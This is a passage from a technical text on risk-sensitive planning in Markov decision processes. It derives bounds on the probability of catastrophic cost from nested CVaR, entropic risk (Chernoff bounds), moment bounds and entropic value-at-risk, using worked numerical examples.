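Huang and colleagues describe the expectation as a lower bound for any coherent measure. This is slightly too general, because a measure that returns the cost in one designated scenario is coherent and can be below the mean. The bound holds if the adversary can leave the model's probabilities unchanged, which is the case for both CVaR and mean-semideviation.

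The middle term of the inequality, $E[C]/c$, is always at least as tight a bound as the nested measure's $V/c$, and the ordinary recursion computes $E[C]$ for any fixed policy. For the plant, $E[C]/c$ is 0.01 and $V/c$ is 1. For the ship, they are 0.08 and 0.65. So $V$ adds nothing for an operator who trusts her model and wants only the bound from Markov's inequality.

Without knowing which one-step measure produced $V$, a reader cannot improve on $V/c$ as an upper bound on the probability that the total cost reaches $c$. This is because the expectation is itself a nested measure, and a cost that equals $c$ with probability $V/c$ and is otherwise zero has expectation $V$.

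For nested CVaR, however, a much better bound is available. If the cost is nonnegative, the level is $\alpha$ at every step and $V$ is below $c$, then

$$P(C \ge c) \le 1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{V}{c}\Bigr)^{\alpha}.$$

To prove this, replace the cost by the catastrophe indicator, which is 1 if $C \ge c$ and 0 otherwise. Since $C$ is at least $c$ times the indicator, the nested CVaR of the indicator is at most $V/c$. For each history, let $u$ be 1 minus the nested CVaR of the indicator. We claim that the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that history, is at least $u^\alpha$. At the end of the process, this probability and $u^\alpha$ are either both 0 or both 1.

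For an earlier step, suppose the claim holds for every possible next history. One-step CVaR looks at the worst $\alpha$ share of these. Let $m$ be the average of $u$ over this share, which is also the value of $u$ now, and let $w$ be the largest $u$ within the share. Outside the share, $u$ is at least $w$. Because $x^\alpha$ is concave, its average over the share is at least $(m/w)\,w^\alpha$. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is therefore at least

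$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{w}\,w^\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w^\alpha = w^\alpha\Bigl[1 - \alpha\Bigl(1 - \frac{m}{w}\Bigr)\Bigr] \ge w^\alpha\Bigl(\frac{m}{w}\Bigr)^\alpha = m^\alpha.$$

The last step is Bernoulli's inequality, $(1-x)^\alpha \le 1 - \alpha x$. (If $w = 0$, then $m = 0$ and there is nothing to prove.)

For the ship, the bound is $1 - 0.35^{0.1} \approx 0.0997$, while the true probability is 0.08 and Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.65. For the process with a steady hazard over 100 steps, the bound is 0.0956 and the true probability is 0.0952. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. Because the hazard example nearly reaches the bound, no bound using only $V/c$ and $\alpha$ could be noticeably tighter at that example's values.

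When $V$ is small compared with $c$, the bound is close to $\alpha V/c$, the value from the static formula. For example, if $V$ is a tenth of $c$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is 0.0105 and the static formula gives 0.0100. The inequality also limits how far nested CVaR can understate static CVaR for an all-or-nothing cost. The ratio of nested to static CVaR is lowest when the probability of catastrophe equals $\alpha$, and even then it is at least $1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$, which is always above 63 per cent.

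If the operator uses the corrected formula, a low nested CVaR proves that a catastrophic total is unlikely. The belief that nesting is safe, as practitioners state it, is therefore only slightly wrong in this respect. The larger problem is that nested values can overstate risk. The plant's nested value of 100 gives no information about a catastrophe level of 100, and an operator who compares policies by such values may reject the safest one.

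Undiscounted nested entropic risk has neither problem, because it equals static entropic risk and so depends only on the distribution of the total cost. For the ship at $\beta = 1$, the value is $\log(1 + 0.08\,(e-1)) \approx 0.129$ whether the operator computes it in one stage or two. Since the cost is all-or-nothing, she can recover the probability, 0.08, exactly from this value.

### Consistent choice and wrong models

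Defenders of nested measures can reply that these criticisms judge the value by something it was never meant to measure. The course notes *DP for dynamic risk measures* treat minimising static risk and minimising dynamic risk as two separate formulations of a risk-aware MDP. On this view, nested CVaR is a separate objective rather than a poor approximation of a true risk given by static CVaR.

One argument for nested measures is that they are time-consistent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) points out that optimising a static measure often leads to a precommitment strategy. If nobody can hold the operator or her successor to the original target, no one will carry out the plan whose static CVaR was computed at the start, and a guarantee about that plan is useless.

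The other argument is protection against model error, and here the nested value does bound the probability of catastrophe. It bounds the expected cost under every law that the adversary may choose, so Markov's inequality gives $P(C \ge c) \le V/c$ under each of those laws. The mean under the model gives such a bound only for the model's own law. For the ship, the nested value of 0.65 is exactly the probability of sinking if storms and rocks are both ten times as likely as in the model. An operator who doubts her probabilities to that extent should take 0.65 seriously as a probability of sinking, but she would be wrong to multiply it by 0.1.

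Both arguments are good reasons to choose a policy by a nested measure, but they don't justify reading the measure's value as a statement about the tail under the model. An operator can choose the policy with the nested recursion and then separately estimate the probability that its total cost exceeds the catastrophe threshold. For instance, if 10,000 independent simulated trajectories contain no catastrophe, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the policy's probability of catastrophe under the model is below about 0.0003.

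## Chernoff bounds on the probability of catastrophic cost

An entropic risk converts directly into an upper bound on $P(C \ge c)$. The bound holds for every policy and every $\beta > 0$, and the recursion that computes the risk needs no record of past cost. The bound is fairly close to the true probability when a catastrophic total is the sum of many small independent costs, but it can be far too high when the total comes from one rare event that costs much more than $c$.

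### From entropic risk to a certificate

The variable $e^{\beta C}$ is positive whatever the sign of the cost, and it reaches $e^{\beta c}$ exactly when $C$ reaches $c$. Markov's inequality, applied to this variable, therefore gives

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{E[e^{\beta C}]}{e^{\beta c}} = \exp\bigl(-\beta\,[\,c - \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C)\,]\bigr), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

This is the Chernoff bound. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces the one-line argument to Bernstein in 1924. The bound is below 1 only if the entropic risk is below $c$.

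For a fixed policy, one backward pass of the exponential recursion computes $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C)$, which gives a proven upper bound on the policy's probability of catastrophe under the model. The bound is valid for any $\beta$, so the operator can try as many values as she likes and keep the lowest bound. She needs no statistical correction for trying several values, because she computes each bound from the model rather than estimating it from data.

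Someone else can check the certificate without repeating the search. Suppose the operator hands over a table $U_t(s)$ that is nonnegative at the end and satisfies

$$U_t(s) \ge \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\bigl(g + U_{t+1}(s')\bigr)$$

in every earlier state, under the policy's action there. Because entropic risk is monotone, $U_0(s_0)$ is at least the true entropic risk, and inserting it into the Chernoff bound gives a valid, possibly looser, bound. Rounding the table upwards is therefore harmless. For a discounted total, the recursion that keeps $\beta$ fixed also gives an upper bound on the entropic risk, so an operator can use its value in the same way.

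To choose a policy as well, she runs the recursion with the minimisation included. At each $\beta$ this finds the policy with the lowest entropic risk, which is also the policy with the lowest Chernoff bound at that $\beta$. She then searches over $\beta$. The order of the two minimisations does not matter:

$$\min_\pi\,\inf_{\beta>0}\, e^{-\beta c}\,E_\pi\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr] = \inf_{\beta>0}\,\min_\pi\, e^{-\beta c}\,E_\pi\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr].$$

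The result is a deterministic Markov policy with a certificate. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* proposes this approach instead of minimising the threshold probability directly, which would require including the remaining budget in the state.

### One hundred small risks at c = 5

In the earlier example, each of 100 independent steps costs 1 with probability 0.01, and the entropic risk at $\beta = 1.65$ is 2.50. If a total of 5 is catastrophic, the bound is $\exp(-1.65 \times 2.50) \approx 0.016$. Other values of $\beta$ give weaker bounds:

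| $\beta$ | Entropic risk | Bound on $P(C \ge 5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.037 |
| 1.65 | 2.50 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 5.82 | above 1 |

Markov's inequality applied to $C$ itself gives only 0.2.

The entropic adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $e^{\beta C}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The derivative of the bound's logarithm with respect to $\beta$ is the adversary's expected cost minus $c$, so the bound is lowest at the $\beta$ where this expected cost equals $c$. Here that requires raising the chance of a cost at each step from 0.01 to 0.05, which gives $e^\beta = 5.21$ and $\beta \approx 1.65$. At this $\beta$ the bound equals $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\mathrm{KL} \approx 4.13$ is the adversary's divergence from the model.

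The true probability of a total of 5 or more is about 0.0034, so the best bound is 4.7 times too high.

### The missing prefactor

Let $Q^*$ be the adversary's distribution. Since $P(\omega) = Q^*(\omega)\,e^{-\beta C(\omega)}\,E[e^{\beta C}]$, summing over the trajectories with $C \ge c$ gives an exact formula:

$$P(C \ge c) = e^{-\beta c}E\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr] \times E_{Q^*}\bigl[e^{-\beta(C-c)}\,\mathbf{1}\{C \ge c\}\bigr].$$

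The first factor is the Chernoff bound. The second, called the prefactor, is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 gives the bound. Under $Q^*$ the total has mean 5 but equals 5 with probability only 0.18. Totals below 5 contribute nothing to the prefactor, and each unit above 5 divides a trajectory's contribution by 5.21. The contributions sum to 0.213, so the probability being bounded is $0.0161 \times 0.213 = 0.0034$.

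Large-deviation theory describes what happens to the two factors as the process gets longer. Suppose $n$ independent steps have the same distribution of costs and $c$ grows in proportion to $n$. Cramér's theorem states that $\frac{1}{n}\log P(C \ge c)$ converges to the exponent of the best Chernoff bound, which is the same for every $n$. The bound therefore has the correct exponential rate. As *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) explains, the Bahadur–Rao theorem goes further and approximates the probability itself. Moulin (2013), in *The Log-Volume of Optimal Codes for Memoryless Channels*, gives a version for costs on an evenly spaced grid of values. For whole-number costs it reads

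$$P(C \ge c) \approx \frac{e^{-\beta c}\,E[e^{\beta C}]}{(1 - e^{-\beta})\sqrt{2\pi v}},$$

where $\beta$ is the best value and $v$ is the variance of the total under $Q^*$. In the example $v = 4.75$ and the prefactor is about 0.227, which gives an estimate of 0.0036. That is within about 6 per cent of the true probability, but it is an approximation and not a bound, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

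With 1,000 steps and a catastrophic total of 50, the prefactor shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$ and the bound is about 14 times too high. But its exponent is proportionally more accurate. The bound is $e^{-41.3}$ and the probability is about $e^{-43.9}$, compared with $e^{-4.1}$ and $e^{-5.7}$ for 100 steps.

*Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* relies on this accuracy when it treats finding the algorithm with the best Chernoff bound as "morally the same task" as finding the best algorithm. The analogous claim for policies is plausible if catastrophe requires many small independent costs. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* similarly notes that the bounds are tighter for light tails, and so for MDPs with rich reward signals. A table of remaining budgets also grows fastest in these MDPs, so the bound is most accurate where the exact method needs the most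 computation.

### Two policies in the wrong order

Policy A costs 10 with probability 0.01, and policy B costs 30 with probability 0.005. Otherwise, both cost nothing. If a total cost of 10 or more is catastrophic, B is half as likely as A to be catastrophic.

For A the bound is $0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-10\beta}$, which approaches the true probability as $\beta$ grows. For B it is

$$0.995\,e^{-10\beta} + 0.005\,e^{20\beta}.$$

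The bound is smallest at $\beta \approx 0.153$, where it is about 0.32, or 64 times the true probability. An operator who chooses the policy with the smaller bound will choose A.

The bound is loose for B because it replaces the indicator of catastrophe, which is 1 if $C \ge c$ and 0 otherwise, with $e^{\beta(C-c)}$, which is 1 at $C = c$ and keeps growing above it. At the best $\beta$, a cost of 30 has weight 21.5 instead of 1 and contributes 0.107 to the bound. Outcomes that cost nothing, whose indicator is 0, contribute the other 0.215. Raising $\beta$ would increase the first contribution, and lowering it would increase the second.

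B's loss of 30 may be worse than A's loss of 10, so an operator who cares about the size of the loss beyond $c$ may prefer A. That preference would not be based on A being less likely to reach $c$.

### A single loss and the size of β

Suppose the total is $L$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $c = L$. No overshoot is possible, and at a fixed $\beta$ the bound is

$$e^{-\beta L}\bigl[\,1 - p + p\,e^{\beta L}\,\bigr] = p + (1-p)\,e^{-\beta L}.$$

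The second term is the error, and it becomes as small as $p$ only once

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{L}\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This is almost the value, found earlier, at which a rare loss starts to dominate the exponential expectation. For policy A it is about 0.46. If an operator chooses $\beta = 0.1$ because it describes her attitude to ordinary losses, the certificate is 0.37, although the true probability is 0.01.

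A large $\beta$ does not loosen the bound if $L$ is the worst possible total. If larger totals are possible, even very unlikely ones can make the bound much looser. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of losing 30 to policy A barely changes the probability of reaching 10, but raises the best bound from 0.01 to 0.029.

If no total can be negative, a small change removes the error for a single loss. The variable $e^{\beta C} - 1$ is then nonnegative too, and Markov's inequality gives

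$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{E[e^{\beta C}] - 1}{e^{\beta c} - 1}.$$

For a single loss this bound equals $p$ at every $\beta$. It is never higher than the ordinary Chernoff bound when that bound is below 1. Both bounds use the same exponential expectation, so the same policy minimises both at any given $\beta$, and the operator can make the correction without a new recursion. In the 100-step example the correction only lowers the bound from 0.0161 to 0.0158. For policy B the corrected bound is lowest as $\beta$ approaches 0, where it becomes Markov's bound $E[C]/c = 0.015$. This is far lower than 0.32 but still ranks B as worse than A.

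A second change deals with overshoot within a single step. If no step cost is negative, the operator can replace every step cost above $c$ with $c$ before running the recursion. This doesn't affect whether the total reaches $c$. If no step costs more than $c$, nothing has changed, and if some step does, that step alone brings both the original and the capped total to $c$. If B's loss of 30 falls in one step, capping reduces it to 10:

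| Quantity at $c = 10$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Best Chernoff bound | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Corrected for nonnegative costs | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Corrected, with capped step costs | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Capping doesn't help if the loss of 30 arrives as three charges of 10 in successive steps. Counting could stop after the first charge only if the state recorded that the total had already reached $c$.

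### Heavy tails

The theorem in TU Berlin's *The Chernoff Bound* requires the exponential moment $E[e^{\beta C}]$ to exist for $\beta$ near zero. It always exists in a finite MDP with a fixed horizon, because the total cost is bounded. With an unlimited horizon it may exist only for small $\beta$, but that can be enough to give a useful bound. For example, the earlier process that costs 1 per step and stops with probability 0.5 after each step has infinite entropic risk once $\beta$ reaches about 0.693. At $\beta = 0.64$, the bound on the probability of a total of 21 or more is about 0.000027, while the true probability is about one in a million.

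If a cost $C$ has a heavy tail, $E[e^{\beta C}]$ is infinite for every $\beta > 0$, so the Chernoff bound gives no information. For example, suppose a repair costs at least $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for every $x \ge 1$. The mean cost is only 1.5, and the cost reaches 100 with probability one in a million. But $E[e^{\beta C}]$ is still infinite, because $e^{\beta x}$ grows faster than $x^{-3}$ shrinks.

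A modeller might try to avoid this by treating every repair cost above 1,000 as exactly 1,000. The moment is then finite, but the bound remains poor. A cost of 1,000 has probability $10^{-9}$ and contributes $10^{-9}e^{900\beta}$ to the bound on $P(C \ge 100)$, so the bound can be below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.023. A repair costs at least 1, so for these $\beta$ the bound is at least $e^{-99 \times 0.023}$, or about 0.10. With a cut-off of 10,000, no $\beta$ gives a bound below 0.75. The bound therefore depends mainly on an arbitrary modelling choice about costs far above the catastrophic level. Capping costs at $c = 100$, as described above, leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged, and for a single repair the bound then approaches one in a million as $\beta$ grows.

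Ordinary moments are another option. For a nonnegative cost, Markov's inequality applied to $C^k$ gives

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{E[C^k]}{c^k}.$$

For the repair, the second moment is 3 and the bound at $c = 100$ is 0.0003, with no cut-off needed. Even when the exponential moment is finite, the best moment bound is at least as tight as the best Chernoff bound, as *Operational Interpretations of the Chernoff Inequality* (2019) notes. Expanding the exponential shows why:

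$$\frac{E[e^{\beta C}]}{e^{\beta c}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-\beta c}\,\frac{(\beta c)^k}{k!} \times \frac{E[C^k]}{c^k}.$$

The weights $e^{-\beta c}(\beta c)^k/k!$ sum to 1, so the Chernoff bound is a weighted average of the moment bounds and cannot be below the smallest of them. For the 100 small risks, the eighth moment gives a bound of 0.0099, while the Chernoff bound is 0.016.

For a fixed policy, one backward pass computes all moments up to the eighth, so an operator who has already chosen her policy should prefer them. Moments are less useful for choosing a policy because, as shown earlier, past cost can reverse the ranking of two actions by their second moments, so no recursion on the original states can reliably minimise moments.

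### Searching over β with a guarantee

For a fixed policy, the logarithm of the Chernoff bound is convex in $\beta$, and a few evaluations are enough to find its minimum. If the policy can change with $\beta$, the function to minimise is the pointwise minimum of many convex functions, which can have several local minima. A descent method may then stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

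Proposition 3.2 of *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* gives a grid of values that is fine enough. The paper works with rewards and negative $\beta$; in costs the statement is as follows. Subtract the catastrophic level from the total and choose units so that $C - c$ always lies between $-T$ and $T$. Suppose that for some $a > 0$ and $p > 0$, the total exceeds $c$ by at least $a$ with probability at least $p$ under every policy. Let $B$ be the lowest Chernoff bound that any policy achieves at any $\beta$. The operator runs the recursion at values of $\beta$ from 0 to $\log(1/p)/a$, with a spacing of $2\log(1+\varepsilon)/T$, and keeps the policy with the lowest bound $\tilde B$. Then

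$$P(C \ge c) \le \tilde B \quad\text{and}\quad B \le \tilde B \le (1+\varepsilon)\,B.$$

The grid's range is wide enough because $\beta = 0$ gives a bound of exactly 1, and for any $\beta$ above $\log(1/p)/a$ the overshoot alone contributes more than 1 to every policy's bound. Its spacing is fine enough because the slope of the bound's logarithm in $\beta$ is the adversary's expected value of $C - c$, which lies between $-T$ and $T$. The nearest grid value is at most $\log(1+\varepsilon)/T$ from the best $\beta$, so using it multiplies the bound by at most $1+\varepsilon$.

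The number of runs is about $T\log(1/p)/(2a\log(1+\varepsilon))$. For the 100 small risks, the total exceeds 5 by at least 3 with probability $8.2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the grid has to reach $\beta = 3.9$. An accuracy of 10 per cent then takes about 2,000 runs. Many neighbouring values of $\beta$ give the same policy, and the paper's main algorithm uses this to avoid most of the computation.

The assumption excludes some easy problems. If some policy is certain to keep the total below $c$, no suitable $p$ exists. The best bound then approaches 0 as $\beta$ grows, and the worst-case recursion finds such a policy directly.

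The factor $1+\varepsilon$ compares $\tilde B$ with the best Chernoff bound $B$, not with the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe. If the operator can choose only between policies A and B, the method can get arbitrarily close to the best bound of 0.01 and selects A, but the lowest achievable probability is 0.005. A finer grid can't eliminate the difference between 0.01 and 0.005.

### What a large bound leaves open

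A method for certifying safety is sound if every policy it certifies is safe, and complete if it certifies a policy whenever a safe one exists. The Chernoff method is sound under the model but not complete. An operator who requires a probability of catastrophe below 0.05 can trust any policy with a bound of 0.016, but a bound of 0.32 is no reason to reject a policy. Policy B meets her requirement by a wide margin.

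The method can even give an uninformative bound for every policy. In the earlier example with three rounds, an operator either accepts a cost of 1 or tosses a coin for a cost of 0 or 2 in each round, and a total of 3 or more is catastrophic. Every policy has an expected total of 3. Entropic risk is never below the mean, so every policy's Chernoff bound is at least 1 at every $\beta$, even though the best policy's probability of catastrophe is only 0.375.

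To show that a policy is dangerous, the operator needs a lower bound on the probability. The entropic recursion provides a simple one. Let $c'$ be the highest possible total below $c$ and $M$ the highest possible total of all. Then $E[e^{\beta C}]$ is at most $e^{\beta c'}$ times the probability of staying below $c$ plus $e^{\beta M}$ times the probability of reaching it. If $W$ is the lowest value of $E[e^{\beta C}]$ that any policy achieves, rearranging gives, for every policy,

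$$P(C \ge c) \ge \frac{W - e^{\beta c'}}{e^{\beta M} - e^{\beta c'}}.$$

In the three-round example, $W = e^{3\beta}$, $c' = 2$ and $M = 6$. The right-hand side approaches 0.25 as $\beta$ approaches 0, so no plan, even one that tracks past cost, can bring the probability below 0.25. A target of 0.05 is therefore unachievable.

This lower bound is useful only if the total cannot go far above $c$. For the 100 small risks, where $M = 100$, it is practically zero. *A Reversion of the Chernoff Bound* (Theodosopoulos, 2005) constructs lower bounds that also use only the exponential moments. It does this by reweighting the distribution as the entropic adversary does. Such a bound applies to one random variable, so it can show that a particular policy is dangerous but not that every policy is.

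### When the model is wrong

The certificate is a statement about the model's distribution $P$. The variational formula for entropic risk shows how far the expected cost can move if the true distribution is some other $Q$. If $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \le r$, then

$$E_Q[C] \le \inf_{\beta>0}\Bigl\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \frac{r}{\beta}\Bigr\}.$$

In the earlier example, where the true chance of a cost at each of the 100 steps is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the divergence is 0.39. Choosing the best value, $\beta = 0.70$, lowers the guarantee from 2.74 to 2.00, which is exactly the true mean.

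However, a good bound on the mean does not guarantee a good bound on the tail. With a mean of 2, Markov's inequality gives only $P(C \ge 5) \le 0.4$. The certificate of 0.016 no longer holds, because the true probability has risen to 0.051.

Other distributions at the same divergence are much worse. An adversary who wants only to make catastrophe likely can raise the probability of every trajectory with $C \ge 5$ by one common factor and lower all the others by another. If this raises the probability of catastrophe from $p$ to $q$, the divergence is

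$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With a divergence of 0.39, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.0034 to about 0.14, and a probability of one in a million to about 0.04. The second increase is possible because moving a little probability to a very rare event adds little to the divergence. An operator who knows only that her model is within a divergence of 0.39 of the truth therefore cannot certify any small probability of catastrophe that depends on much rarer events.

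Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, conclude that the KL formula is not useful for rare events, and replace KL with a family of divergences named after Rényi. For an event $A$ and any $k > 1$, their bound amounts to

$$Q(A) \le P(A)^{1-1/k}\,\Bigl(E_P\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{Q}{P}\Bigr)^{k}\Bigr]\Bigr)^{1/k},$$

which also follows from Hölder's inequality. The last factor is large if $Q$ makes some trajectories far more likely than $P$ does, even if those trajectories are rare. If the true chance of a cost at each step is 0.02, the bound at $k = 2.35$ turns the certificate of 0.016 into 0.196, which is valid under the true model. For an event with a probability of one in a million under the model, the bound at $k = 3.4$ is about 0.00034, compared with the 0.04 that the KL limit allows.

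For this protection, the operator has to know more about her error, because she must bound a high moment of $Q/P$ instead of the average of its logarithm. If she is only unsure whether the chance of a cost might be as high as 0.02, she can rerun the exponential recursion with 0.02. The best Chernoff bound is then also 0.196.

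## Entropic value-at-risk as a computable bound on CVaR and VaR

For a given catastrophic level $c$, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the total cost reaches $c$. An operator can also fix a small tail probability $\alpha$ and use the same method to find the lowest cost level that it can guarantee will be reached with probability at most $\alpha$. Ahmadi-Javid introduced this level in 2012 as the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR. It bounds both the VaR and the CVaR of the total cost from above, and the operator can minimise it on the original states, without tracking past cost.

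### Solving the Chernoff bound for the cost level

At a given $\beta$, the Chernoff bound on $P(C \ge z)$ is $\exp(-\beta[z - \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C)])$. Setting it equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $z$ gives

$$z = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}.$$

The cost exceeds this level with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the value of $\beta$. EVaR is the lowest such level:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{\beta > 0}\Bigl\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}\Bigr\}.$$

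*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) defines EVaR for rewards, so it takes a supremum and subtracts the second term. It also uses $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so its $\alpha = 0.95$ corresponds to 0.05 here.

The policy that runs the worn pump costs 10 with probability 0.01. For $\alpha = 0.05$, its level is 15.3 at $\beta = 0.2$, 7.80 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 8.40 at $\beta = 1$, with a minimum of about 7.68 near $\beta = 0.58$. The VaR of the same cost is 0 and its CVaR is 2.

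If the worst possible cost has probability $\alpha$ or more, the level falls towards that cost as $\beta$ grows, and EVaR equals the worst cost. The policy that replaces a worn pump meets this condition because it costs 1.5 with probability 0.1, so its EVaR is 1.5. Servicing the pump at the start has an EVaR of 0.2, so at this $\alpha$, EVaR ranks the three policies in the same order as CVaR.

EVaR inverts the best Chernoff bound in the same way that VaR inverts the threshold probability. $\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)$ is below $c$ exactly when some $\beta$ gives a Chernoff bound on $P(C \ge c)$ below $\alpha$. An operator who already has a fixed $c$ therefore gains nothing by computing EVaR. It is useful to an operator who has chosen a tail probability $\alpha$ instead, or who wants a limit on the average cost in the tail.

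### Why VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR

Every outcome in the worst $\alpha$ share has a total cost of at least the VaR, so the average over that share, the CVaR, is at least the VaR.

The comparison with EVaR uses the CVaR adversary, who may choose any distribution $Q$ that multiplies no probability by more than $1/\alpha$. For such a $Q$, $\log(Q/P)$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ in every outcome. Its average under $Q$, which is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, therefore cannot exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$ either. The variational formula for entropic risk then gives, for every $\beta > 0$,

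$$E_Q[C] \le \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \le \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}.$$

Maximising the left side over the adversary's choices gives the CVaR, and minimising the right side over $\beta$ gives the EVaR. Therefore

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C).$$

The second step of the argument needs only the limit on the divergence, so EVaR bounds the expected cost under every $Q$ within that limit. One such $Q$ reaches the bound, which gives the dual form of EVaR:

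$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_Q \bigl\{E_Q[C] : \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \le \log(1/\alpha)\bigr\}.$$

To find it, differentiate the level $z$ with respect to $\beta$ and set the result to zero. This gives

$$\beta\,E_{Q^*}[C] - \log E_P\bigl[e^{\beta C}\bigr] = \log(1/\alpha),$$

where $Q^*$ is the entropic adversary's distribution, proportional to $P e^{\beta C}$. The left side is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q^* \,\|\, P)$, so $Q^*$ uses up the whole limit. Dividing by $\beta$ shows that its expected cost is the EVaR. (If no finite $\beta$ is best, the worst cost has probability $\alpha$ or more, and the adversary can make it certain without exceeding the limit.)

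In the pump example, the limit is $\log 20 \approx 3.00$. An adversary who raises the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.768 incurs a divergence of

$$0.768\,\log\frac{0.768}{0.01} + 0.232\,\log\frac{0.232}{0.99} \approx 3.00,$$

and the expected cost becomes 7.68, in agreement with the direct calculation. The CVaR adversary has to stop at a failure probability of 0.20. It faces a cap on the increase in every single outcome, whereas the EVaR adversary faces a limit only on the average logarithm of the increase.

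### Coherent, unlike entropic risk

The dual form shows that EVaR is coherent, because it is a worst expected cost over a set of distributions that depends on $\alpha$ and the model but not on the cost. Entropic risk cannot be written this way, because it subtracts a penalty of $1/\beta$ units of cost per unit of divergence, and doubling all costs halves that penalty relative to the costs. EVaR instead limits the divergence itself, and this limit does not depend on the scale of the costs.

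The scaling rule for entropic risk leads to the same conclusion. For $k > 0$,

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(kC) = \inf_{\beta>0}\Bigl\{k\,\mathrm{ERM}_{k\beta}(C) + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}\Bigr\} = k\,\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C),$$

since replacing $k\beta$ by a new variable takes the factor $k$ out of both terms. The search over $\beta$ thus corrects for the unit of cost. If the pump's costs are in thousands of dollars and an analyst re-enters them in dollars, the best $\beta$ falls from 0.58 to 0.00058 and the EVaR becomes about 7,680 dollars.

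Two copies of the pump's gamble that always fail together have an EVaR of 15.35, exactly twice that of one copy. By contrast, their entropic risk at $\beta = 0.5$ was about six times that of one copy. If the copies fail independently, their EVaR is 9.49.

### How loose the bound is

Hau and colleagues write that EVaR is very close to CVaR in many settings, but add that they know of no systematic analysis of the error. Five costs at $\alpha = 0.05$ show how much it varies:

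| Cost | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and variance 1 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 2.45 |
| 100 steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.01 | 3 | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| 1 per step, stopping with probability 0.5 after each | 5 | 6.25 | 8.82 |
| 10 with probability 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 7.68 |
| 10 with probability one in a million | 0 | 0.0002 | 2.58 |

For a normally distributed total cost, the entropic risk is the mean plus $\beta\sigma^2/2$, and the best $\beta$ gives an EVaR of the mean plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)}$. Hau and colleagues use a sum of five independent normal rewards as their example. For the corresponding costs, each with unit variance, the CVaR of the total at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 4.61 and the EVaR is 5.47, while nested CVaR adds the CVaRs of the five costs and gives 10.31.

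For a single rare loss, EVaR is a loose bound on CVaR. In the last row it is about 13,000 times the CVaR, because the divergence is an average of logarithms and barely limits how much probability an adversary can move to a very rare event. With a divergence of 3.00, the adversary can raise a probability of one in a million to 0.258. An operator who fears one rare disaster should therefore not treat EVaR as an estimate of CVaR.

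It remains a valid bound in every row, though, and this makes it usable where nested CVaR was not. For a nonnegative cost whose EVaR is below $c$, replacing the CVaR by the EVaR in the static formula gives

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C)}{c}.$$

For the worn pump and $c = 10$ the right side is 0.038, and the true probability is 0.01.

### Minimising EVaR over policies

EVaR is a minimum over $\beta$, and the operator also minimises over policies $\pi$. She can carry out the two minimisations in either order:

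$$\min_\pi \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{\beta>0} h(\beta), \qquad h(\beta) = \min_\pi \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(C) + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}.$$

Solving the exponential Bellman equation gives the inner minimum for each $\beta$. If some $\beta$ minimizes $h$, a policy optimal for entropic risk at that $\beta$ is also optimal for EVaR. Some deterministic Markov policy therefore does as well under EVaR as any history-dependent policy, which is not true of CVaR.

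The outer search needs care because $h$ can have several local minima. Hau and colleagues prove this with an example that, stated in costs, is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that costs 3 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$, $h$ falls to 1.011 near $\beta = 1.07$, where the gamble is the better action. It then rises to 1.37 at $\beta = 1.87$, where the sure payment becomes the better action, and falls towards 1 as $\beta$ grows. A descent method that starts at a low $\beta$ would stop at 1.011 and miss the lower values at large $\beta$.

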